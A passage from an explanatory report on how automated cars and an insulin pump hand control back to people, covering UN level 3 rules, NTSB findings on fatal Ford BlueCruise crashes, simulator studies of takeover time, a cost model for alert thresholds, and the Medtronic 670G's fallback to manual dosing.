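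The United Nations text also forbids the car from automatically switching to a lesser form of continuous assistance when the system turns off, which could leave the driver unsure who is steering. The only exception is that the car may reduce its steering support gradually while the driver gets used to steering. After a fallback stop, the driver cannot use the system again until the car is restarted.

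### Level 3 cars in 2026

These rules apply to few of the cars on sale. In February 2026, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered level 3 automation, and both companies were already withdrawing it.

BMW introduced its system in March 2024 for an extra €6,000. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, so it was mainly useful in traffic jams. BMW planned to drop it when it updated the 7 Series at the end of April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Mercedes had introduced its Drive Pilot in 2022 and later raised its top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. It suspended the system in January 2026, temporarily according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). The suspension left the United States with no eyes-off system in privately owned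 cars, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

S&P Global (2026) expected the updated EQS to lose Drive Pilot as well, and reported that Stellantis had shelved its level 3 programme in 2025. Once dealers have sold the older cars, buyers in Germany and the United States will have no new level 3 car available unless another maker releases one. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the company is developing a version of Drive Pilot for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Ford plans a level 3 system for 2028, according to ArcaMax.

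The reasons were mostly commercial. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and weak demand. S&P Global adds that the systems deactivated regularly, which disappointed customers. A system limited to 60 km/h reaches the edge of its operational design domain whenever a traffic jam clears, and the driver who paid to look away has to take over again. The handover rules may have worked as intended but made the product unattractive by requiring too many handovers. Neither maker sold a system that could drive at the full 130 km/h the regulation allows.

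### The next UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved broader rules, the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months.

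According to meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the drafters rely less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. If authorities judge handovers the same way, a manufacturer may have to defend a time budget it chose itself instead of meeting a common minimum.

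The scheme still includes handovers, and the drafting papers use the term "fallback user" for a person who must be ready to take over. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers instructions from people such as police officers directing traffic. One class of system could respond by passing control to the fallback user. Manufacturers could also arrange for remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how each automated feature responds to a failure, whether by a fallback, by redundant equipment or by withdrawing the function.

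The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also warned regulators not to underestimate what they ask of people who must supervise such systems.

### Where BlueCruise stops braking

BMW and Mercedes are turning to more capable level 2 systems like Ford's BlueCruise. In 2025, more than two million Ford cars and trucks had BlueCruise or some of its elements, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

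The fullest public account of how BlueCruise works is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined two Mustang Mach-E crashes. BlueCruise combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, with steering that keeps the car centered in its lane. On certain mapped highways the driver may let go of the wheel at speeds up to 80 mph (129 km/h). Elsewhere, or above that speed, the driver must keep hold of it. The owner's manual makes the driver responsible for watching the road at all times.

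Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph (105 km/h). A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Press reports put the limit slightly lower, at 62 mph in Jacobs's *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford told the NTSB that at higher speeds the sensors must classify objects from further away and are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Braking hard for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash.

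Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, has no such cut-off. It activates only when radar and camera data together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current such systems to react to a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed in the dark.

A Mach-E doing 60 mph may therefore slow down for a broken-down car ahead. At 70 mph its cruise control will not, and at night its emergency braking probably will not either. The driver's stated role does not change at 65 mph, even though the car can do less above that speed. Ford did link the driver's role to speed, but it requires hands to return to the wheel only above 80 mph, 15 mph above the braking threshold. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a level 3 car would not be allowed to drive itself at 70 mph if it could not stop behind a stationary vehicle at that speed.

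The owner's manual does not mention that the cruise control stops reacting to stationary vehicles above a certain speed, so drivers could hardly have learned of this limit by reading it. The manual does state that the cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes, and it warns of poor detection of unlit vehicles at night. But it describes emergency braking as able to detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed.

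The argument for leaving all this out is that a level 2 driver needs no notice, because a driver who is watching the road will see a stopped car and brake, whatever the cruise control does. That depends on drivers watching, and the two crashes show how poorly the car could detect whether they were.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of an interstate in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the limit was 70 mph. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered away.

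In the last five seconds, while the car covered about 167 metres, its driver looked at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. He mostly looked at the central screen, which would have been showing directions to a charging station. The camera that monitors the driver's eyes recorded this, but its software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

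The software did so because it relies on a timer. It treats a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away, and then issues alerts that grow more urgent until the car slows or stops. A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer, so a driver could in principle look at the road about 4% of the time and never get an alert.

Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times the driver applied force to the wheel within two seconds. He was evidently willing to respond when told that his role had changed. But touching a wheel is easier than recognising a stopped car in the dark, so his quick responses do not show that a warning would have saved the Honda's driver.

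The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Prius died. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was probably using her phone. The monitoring camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

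Notice of the 65 mph limit would probably not have helped an intoxicated driver much. She might well also have passed the availability check in the UN rule, since drunk people still blink and move their heads. A lower speed would have helped more. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or to make the collision less severe. Ford offers cruise control that reads speed limits, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and they can set the cruise control to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. Even at that setting, that cruise control would have held the car to 65 mph if it had read the roadworks sign correctly.

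Other drivers also had trouble avoiding the stopped cars. Moments before each crash, the driver ahead of the Ford had swerved round the stopped car, and in Philadelphia that driver lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB still gave each Ford driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, and linked it to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it listed as contributing factors the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda and the place where the Honda had stopped, possibly because its driver was drunk. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the Ford driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise.

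Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University, said in an Associated Press article carried by WTOP that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably stop paying attention to driving.

### What Ford knew about missed warnings

Ford had studied this risk before BlueCruise went on sale in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reviewed confidential documents from 2018 and 2019 that the company had given to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States.

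In the 2018 study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system made by Ford's rival General Motors, on a highway in Michigan. Eighty percent did not notice the first signal to take back the wheel, a flashing green light. The Journal reports that these drivers noticed later signals, though the figure has since circulated as the share who missed the warnings altogether. A quarter of the drivers wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back if it left its lane, and some said they worried about becoming complacent. General Motors said the study did not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with it.

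In 2019 Ford tested its own system, then in development, on a California highway. 60% of drivers wrongly expected the car to return to its lane by itself, and more than half pressed the wrong button for the cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings.

These results came from people new to the technology, so they probably overstate how confused regular users are. Ford said that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. It also said that it had improved the dashboard graphics and alert wording before the launch, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research had since shown that drivers find the system confusing.

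Better alerts can reduce the number of missed takeover requests, but nothing triggered a request from BlueCruise in San Antonio or Philadelphia. The system had not detected a fault, and Ford did not expect it to handle stationary vehicles at that speed.

### Recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB issued six recommendations on 31 March 2026. It asked Ford to make its monitoring system count short distractions that add up over time, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to allow less speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for all makers of such systems, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can do.

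The remaining three recommendations asked NHTSA to require monitoring that keeps drivers engaged, and to require cars to record how their automation was operating and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the car's sensor detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. Under the UN rule, by contrast, a level 3 system may not start unless its data recorder is working.

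None of the six, as the NTSB summarises them, calls for a signal when the car passes the speed above which it no longer brakes for stationary vehicles. That is probably sensible, because on a highway with a 70 mph limit the signal would be on for most of the journey and drivers would soon stop noticing it. A maximum speed based on capability removes the need for the signal, because the car would not be allowed to drive itself at speeds where it cannot brake for stationary vehicles.

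Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as quoted by Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That finding is consistent with the NTSB's criticism of the design, because the cruise control ignored the stopped cars as Ford had designed it to do.

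Ford also says its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and cites more than half a billion miles of use. That mileage isn't enough to support the claim, because hands-free mode works only on controlled-access highways, and a fair test would compare its crash rate with that of manual driving on the same roads. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Ford has reported 32 since 2021 in which it suspected its automation was engaged, three of them fatal, but the NTSB considers the national data on such crashes incomplete. Ford's claim also excludes inattentive drivers, and the main dispute is whether hands-free driving produces more of them.

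The NTSB can only recommend changes, while NHTSA can order them. NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise when the recommendations came out, according to David Shepardson of Reuters, and said it would review the recommendations.

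## Simulator experiments on how much notice drivers need, and of what kind

The UN rule normally requires a level 3 car to give its driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop. How long drivers need depends on what they were doing when the request came and what they have to do next, since braking on an empty road takes less thought than changing lanes in traffic. Researchers have studied this mostly in driving simulators, where they can safely test dozens of people with the same hazard, such as a crashed car.

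Simulator experiments usually measure takeover time, the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A driver with a time budget of seven seconds and a takeover time of three has four seconds left to steer round the obstacle or stop.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested two short warning times on 32 BMW employees in one of the company's simulators. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The experimenters told the drivers that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a takeover request. After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with a visually demanding task on a tablet or a central screen, the car in front swerved aside and revealed an accident in the lane ahead. At that moment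 a tone sounded and an icon appeared, with half the drivers five seconds from the wreck and half seven seconds away. For comparison, a second group drove the same route by hand, with no tone.

Drivers given five seconds' notice began braking after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given seven began after 3.10. Steering began slightly later, after 2.27 and 3.65 seconds. Drivers given seven seconds' notice therefore reacted more than a second later, which left them less than one extra second for the manoeuvre.

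Gold and colleagues judged each manoeuvre by its peak acceleration, because a car near the limit of its tyres' grip becomes unstable. The distracted drivers averaged 6.8 metres per second squared with five seconds' notice and 5.7 with seven. People who had been driving by hand averaged 2.9 and 1.8 in the same situations. Three of the drivers given five seconds stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Most drivers in both groups changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, which did no harm only because the middle lane was always empty.

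The experiment provides stronger evidence that distraction harms a takeover than that seven seconds of notice are better than five. The difference in acceleration between the two distracted groups was not statistically significant, but after exclusions these groups had only 15 and 13 drivers, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The manual groups were even smaller. However, the drivers given seven seconds relied less on the brakes and checked their mirrors more.

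*Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies of much shorter and much longer time budgets. In one, almost all drivers crashed when they had only two seconds. In the other, drivers' awareness of the situation kept improving as the time budget rose to 20 seconds.

### Handovers without urgency

Most handovers on a working level 3 system, such as those at a motorway exit, would be less urgent than one caused by a crashed car in the lane. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system, and then to take over when the car prompted them, with no danger ahead. The drivers took much longer than those in published studies of urgent takeovers. Those reading the newspaper were slower than those monitoring, and their times varied more.

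Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds among drivers aged 20 to 52 at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The researchers advise designers to look at this range and not just the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

A car following the UN minimum could have started its fallback more than 15 seconds before the slowest driver took over. That driver may still have been able to respond within ten seconds. With no danger in sight, people may finish reading a paragraph and put the newspaper away first, so the range of times reflects both how fast drivers can take over and how soon they choose to. A car that starts to stop on the motorway because its driver has delayed still creates a hazard, but for a planned exit it can avoid this by issuing the takeover request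 earlier.

### What 129 studies have in common

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) statistically compared 129 studies run by the end of 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Comparing conditions within the same study shows which factors make drivers faster or slower:

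| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| A device in the driver's hands | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
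| A chance to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

Holding a phone or tablet delays drivers far more than looking at a fixed screen does. The UN rule requires the car to stop films on its own displays, but this does not affect a device in the driver's hands. The rule's requirement for a sound or vibration is consistent with the last row of the table. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

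The first row extends Gold and colleagues' finding that drivers adjust their speed of response to the time they have. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton shows the same pattern. For time budgets of three, four, six and seven seconds, mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, which left 1.86, 1.95, 3.31 and 3.96 seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers given four seconds therefore had less than a tenth of a second more for the manoeuvre than drivers given three, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

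A mean of 2.72 seconds may be too short for some drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions come from these exceptional cases. The spread of times also grew with the average, so in conditions that slow the typical driver, the slowest drivers tend to fall even further behind.

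### Choosing a time budget

Reviewers have proposed several fixed amounts of notice. One review of eleven studies rated anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and another, of 17 studies, rated ten seconds as adequate. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) examined 100 articles and found recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. Older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. In another study, seven seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

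Liang and colleagues argue against any single figure. They divide the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a driver still has after the first deliberate steering or braking. In the studies that recommended a budget, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. Most of a recommended budget therefore falls after the driver has started to act. The ten seconds in the UN rule is slightly longer than this total, but the total is based on averages and doesn't allow for slower drivers.

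Their alternative is an adaptive budget, in which the car would predict the driver's takeover time from signs such as gaze and hand position, add a buffer, and time the request accordingly. The best-established predictors are the driver's physical readiness and visual attention. Bodily signals such as heart rate are harder to measure and interpret. However, knowing that a driver needs 15 seconds is useful only if the car can detect the limit 15 seconds ahead. Otherwise, it would have to slow down or prevent the driver from becoming so disengaged.

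The review also claims that too much notice is harmful, with results following an inverted U as the time budget grows. Several studies found that beyond some point extra time no longer made takeovers much safer. But the review supports an actual decline mainly by arguing that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, or become less alert. It describes the curve only qualitatively and does not give the number of seconds at which the decline begins.

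### Touching the wheel and driving well

The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio quickly touched the wheel when told to. Takeover time is a stricter measure than time to first touch because it requires deliberate steering or braking, but it too ends before anyone can judge how well the driver copes.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for a minute after the handover. They report results for 37 people who drove on a simulated motorway at the University of Leeds, with automation that held the car at up to 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds. Each time, it became available again after a minute of manual driving.

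For about ten seconds after the switch-off, drivers made few steering corrections, then the corrections rose sharply and the car wandered more in its lane. Steering became stable only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre. Merat and colleagues suggest around 40 seconds as a comfortable transition time. That figure is four times the UN minimum, but it measures how long drivers took to steer steadily after the handover, not how long they took to respond.

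Drivers did better in the drive with regular switch-offs. They looked at the road more steadily and made more steering corrections, while in the other drive their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. The amount the car wandered in its lane did not differ significantly between the drives. Merat and colleagues attribute the advantage to predictability, but their design cannot separate this from distraction, because the second system handed over the car when the driver was looking away from the road. By the second system's third switch-off, around half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. A system that trains drivers to do that might suit level 2, but it removes the main attraction of level 3, which is that drivers can look away.

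*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls this phase stabilisation and describes studies in which drivers never reached it. Some drivers pressed the brake pedal but could then do nothing else to avoid a collision. Other researchers found situations in which stabilisation was almost impossible, and recommended that the car stop automatically without asking the driver.

Researchers also disagree about what a good takeover is. Many count a longer minimum time to collision (the time until the car would hit the obstacle if nothing changed) as a safer result. Liang and colleagues report the objection that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable, and Gold and colleagues add that such braking endangers the cars behind. The time budget that looks best therefore depends partly on how takeover quality is measured.

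### Asking the driver to watch first

In all these experiments, the request meant "drive now". Lu and colleagues tested a system that first asked the driver only to watch the road. The system predicted trouble from a map, which shows where trouble is likely but not whether it will occur.

In a simulator in Munich, the car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h while the driver played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, a voice said "Please monitor". If pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a truck, the car issued a takeover request five seconds before it would hit them and switched its automation off. If nobody appeared, the car drove on and cancelled the request to monitor. In a comparison drive, the same people received only the five-second takeover request. Forty-one people took part, and the main analysis covers 38.

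| Measure | With a request to monitor | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Time from takeover request to braking | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 20.6 | 26.5 |

At 50 km/h, braking 0.44 seconds sooner saves about six metres. Maximum braking did not differ significantly between the two systems. At the crossings without pedestrians, drivers braked in only one of 114 cases, so the early request hardly ever led them to take over needlessly. Thirty-one of the 38 drivers preferred the system with the extra request.

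Part of the benefit may come from having more notice, since the two-stage system gave its first signal twelve seconds ahead and the other gave five seconds' notice. A takeover request at twelve seconds would have been a fairer test of this, but it would have forced drivers to take over at every crossing, because it was too early to tell whether anybody would step out. A request to monitor can come earlier than a justified takeover request, and it demands less of the driver when it proves unnecessary.

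Lu and colleagues then ran a third drive in which the system issued a request to monitor, pedestrians stepped out, and no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had expected a takeover request. The request to monitor had moved the car from level 3 to level 2 for a few seconds, which made the driver responsible for spotting danger. These three drivers had followed the voice instruction without understanding that change. A message such as "Please monitor, I may not warn you" might have helped, but the experiment did not test one.

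Drivers may also stop complying with monitoring requests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues see this as a risk because many such requests require no takeover. In *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, they used video of drivers' eyes, hands and feet to study whether compliance depends on the outcomes of earlier requests.

### A countdown to the end of automation

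When a car's automation will end at a point known exactly in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car can count down to it. The driver then decides when to stop reading and when to take the wheel.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Politis and others that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would still have had more than 20 seconds left. With a ten-second limit, most of these drivers would have had to respond faster than they chose to.

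The figure shows when drivers took over, not how well they drove. Merat's regular switch-offs are indirect evidence that knowing the time in advance helps, though the reservation about distraction applies. The half-second that anticipation saved in the meta-analysis is also indirect evidence. A minute's notice would also leave time for the 35 to 40 seconds of unsteady steering, if drivers took over early and the automation withdrew its steering support gradually, as the UN rule permits.

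A countdown doesn't help with sudden fog, and a forecast that keeps changing could do harm. If roadworks begin a kilometre earlier than the map shows, a driver who was counting on another half-minute may be worse off than a driver with no countdown.

### Displaying uncertainty or explaining the cause

A car can also display how confident it is and let the driver decide whether to take over. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a symbol whenever the situation was unclear, such as when the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. The car never issued a takeover request. According to a summary by Lu and colleagues, drivers who saw the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision when the automation failed.

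Helldin and three colleagues gave drivers a bar that continuously showed the automation's current ability. These drivers were better prepared in critical situations than drivers without the bar. Later studies with coloured or blinking lights had similar results.

Drivers benefit from the display only if they look at it. A continuous display can interrupt the reading or the film that level 3 is supposed to allow, or drivers absorbed in another task can neglect it. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which this happened. A symbol that appears only in unclear situations demands less attention, but it works much like a request to monitor and needs its own threshold for when to appear. These displays suit level 2 better, because level 2 drivers should be watching anyway.

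An explanation of the cause is the least tested of the four. Gold's drivers got a tone and an icon, and Lu's heard "Please take over", which told them what to do but not why. In Merat's simulator, roadside signs explained the incident that ended each drive, but the published comparison covers only the first handover in each drive, several kilometres before the signs. None of these experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation.

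Explanations probably matter little when the driver can see the cause, such as a crashed car or a pedestrian, and more when the cause is hidden, such as a failed sensor on a clear road or the iced probes of flight 447. Hearing or reading an explanation takes time, so a car that can give only five seconds' notice would do better to say "brake" first and explain later, while a minute's notice leaves time for both.

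### When an alert is worth giving

Every method except the continuous display requires the system to decide when a limit is likely enough to warrant alerting the driver, and that decision can be quantified.

Let p be the probability that the system will reach its limit. If the limit comes and the system gave no alert, the handover is late and costs L. If the system gives an alert and the limit never comes, the needless alert costs F. Assume that a timely alert before a real limit costs nothing. Silence then costs pL on average, and an alert costs (1 − p)F. The system should give the alert when

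pL > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + L)

If a late handover is 100 times as bad as a needless alert, L = 100F and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. At exactly that probability, 100 alerts are needless for each useful one. Alerts given at higher probabilities are needless less often, so the overall ratio will be lower than 100 to 1 if many of the limits are easy to foresee.

Suppose the lane markings on one stretch of road are so worn that the car loses them on 3 of every 100 passes. Since 3% is above the threshold, the car should give an alert on every pass. Over about 17 working days, a commuter who drives that stretch twice a day would get one useful alert and 32 needless ones.

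By then the commuter may have stopped looking up. Lu and colleagues cite two studies, from 2016 and 2017, that found a cry-wolf effect, in which frequent alerts that required no action made drivers less willing to rely on them. If F covers only the annoyance of one interruption, it leaves out drivers' reduced willingness to rely on later alerts.

The missing cost can be added. Let d be the amount by which each needless alert lowers the probability that the driver responds to later ones, and n the number of real limits the driver will meet while the effect lasts. If ignoring an alert is as bad as not receiving it, the full cost of a needless alert is

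F + d × n × L

With L = 100F and five real limits to come, the threshold changes as follows:

| Drop in response after each needless alert | Full cost of a needless alert | Threshold | Needless alerts per useful one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F | 1.0% | 100 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.5F | 1.5% | 67 |
| 1 percentage point | 6F | 5.7% | 17 |
| 2 percentage points | 11F | 9.9% | 9 |

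With these illustrative values of d and n, a loss of one percentage point per needless alert is enough to stop the car from alerting the driver to the worn lane markings, because 3% is now below the threshold. An engineer who bases the threshold only on the annoyance of a single alert will therefore set it too low. The same applies to alarms people live with day and night, such as those on insulin pumps.

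A constant rate of missed responses matters much less than a response rate that declines with each needless alert. In Lu's third drive, 35 of 38 drivers (about 92%) avoided the pedestrians. If r is the probability that an alert works, the condition becomes p > F / (F + rL), and setting r to 0.92 raises the threshold only from 0.99% to 1.07%.

The calculation also supports using two kinds of alert, because a needless request to monitor the road is less of a burden than a needless request to take over. If the second is ten times as burdensome as the first, and L is 100 times the burden of the first, the car should request monitoring at about 1% and a takeover at about 9%. Lu's drivers met pedestrians at two of the five crossings in each main drive, so 40% of the requests to monitor proved useful. Their good compliance is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond if only one request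 in a hundred proved useful.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. People in a simulator expect the researchers to have planned something, and they are ready for it. The second takeover in an experiment was one second faster than the first. Lu's drivers had practised one takeover and met pedestrians at four crossings before the drive in which the final request did not come. An owner whose car has issued one takeover request in three months would have had far less practice.

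The sessions are also too short for habits to form. Gold's drivers had used the automation for about 14 minutes when the accident appeared, and Lu's whole experiment took 90 minutes. The decline in response that d represents might take weeks to appear, and so might the complacency that follows months of faultless driving.

Crashes in a simulator have no real consequences, and one of Lu's participants deliberately did not brake for the pedestrians because he was curious whether the car would. The researchers excluded his driving from the analysis, but milder versions of this attitude are harder to spot and could make drivers slower or rougher than they would be in real traffic. But expecting an event makes drivers faster, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

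Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculate from it an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean in the simulator-based literature. This does not justify shorter time budgets, because averages, whether from roads or simulators, don't show how long the slower drivers take.

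Real cars may also give much less notice than the experiments assume. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two cars in situations their steering systems could not handle. On average, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The shortest of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis was 0.69 seconds, so drivers of these cars would have to notice the problem and start steering before the request came.

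## An insulin pump that hands dosing back to its user

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump can give its user an hour and a half to deal with a problem before it switches to manual mode, while a car that follows the UN rule may give its driver ten seconds. But a driver can park, whereas a person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin day and night. The pump's requests for help therefore continue for as long as the person wears it, including during sleep.

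People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. A severe shortage causes diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. A pump user needs background insulin around the clock and an extra dose, called a bolus, with each meal.

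The 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in September 2016, was the first commercial "hybrid closed-loop" system. The loop is closed because a sensor under the skin measures glucose and the pump responds to the readings. *Current Diabetes Technology* explains that the pump adjusts background insulin every five minutes. The system is a hybrid because the user still does part of the work.

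### What the pump does and what the user does

In automatic mode, which Medtronic calls Auto Mode, the pump sets the background insulin from the sensor readings and the user's recent insulin needs. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, the user must enter the carbohydrates in each meal. At least every 12 hours, the user must calibrate the sensor by pricking a finger, measuring glucose with a separate meter and entering the result. If an entered glucose reading is above 150 mg/dL, the pump may recommend a correction bolus. The user also has to answer alerts.

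This division follows the "left over" principle, under which the user does what the automation cannot. The pump cannot detect that its user is about to eat, and the sensor is not accurate enough to use without checks. Calibration alone takes at least 730 finger-pricks a year.

### From automatic mode to manual

When the pump can no longer rely on its readings, it first enters an intermediate mode called Safe Basal. It then delivers background insulin at a constant rate, based on past delivery, and ignores the current sensor reading. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists the triggers and what the user must do about each:

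| Condition | What restores automatic adjustment |
|---|---|
| Background insulin at its minimum for 2½ hours | A finger-prick reading |
| Background insulin at its maximum for 4 hours | A finger-prick reading |
| The sensor may be reading too low | A finger-prick reading |
| A finger-prick reading differs from the sensor by 35% or more | Another reading, or a calibration |
| No sensor data for more than 5 minutes | Nothing, if the signal comes back by itself |
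| The calibration has expired | A calibration |

A long period at either dosing limit suggests that something is wrong. If the sensor reads too high, for example, the pump may keep delivering the maximum while the user's true glucose falls. A finger-prick checks the sensor independently. The 35% rule applies the same check in reverse. When the sensor reads 150 mg/dL, a finger-prick entry of 203 or more puts the pump into Safe Basal.

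Safe Basal fits the rule that authority should not exceed ability. The pump is still allowed to deliver insulin but not to vary the dose. If the user fixes the problem within 90 minutes, automatic adjustment resumes. Otherwise the pump switches to manual mode, delivering background insulin at preset rates and leaving the user to respond to high or low glucose.

Some alarms end automatic mode without this delay. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* lists alarms for blocked insulin flow and high glucose as examples. The user can also switch automatic mode off at any time.

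In manual mode, the pump can suspend insulin when glucose is low or about to become low, but the user has to turn this feature on in a separate menu after automatic dosing stops. A user who has just lost automatic dosing may therefore also lack automatic protection against hypoglycaemia. The pilots of flight 447 similarly lost the autopilot and the stall protection together.

The pump can also hand dosing back while the user is asleep. Suppose it reaches its maximum background dose at 11 p.m., after a late dinner. At 3 a.m. it enters Safe Basal and, by default, sounds an alert for a finger-prick. The user then has 90 minutes to respond, which is ample for someone who is awake, but if the user sleeps through the alert, the pump switches to manual mode at 4:30.

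### How many people stopped

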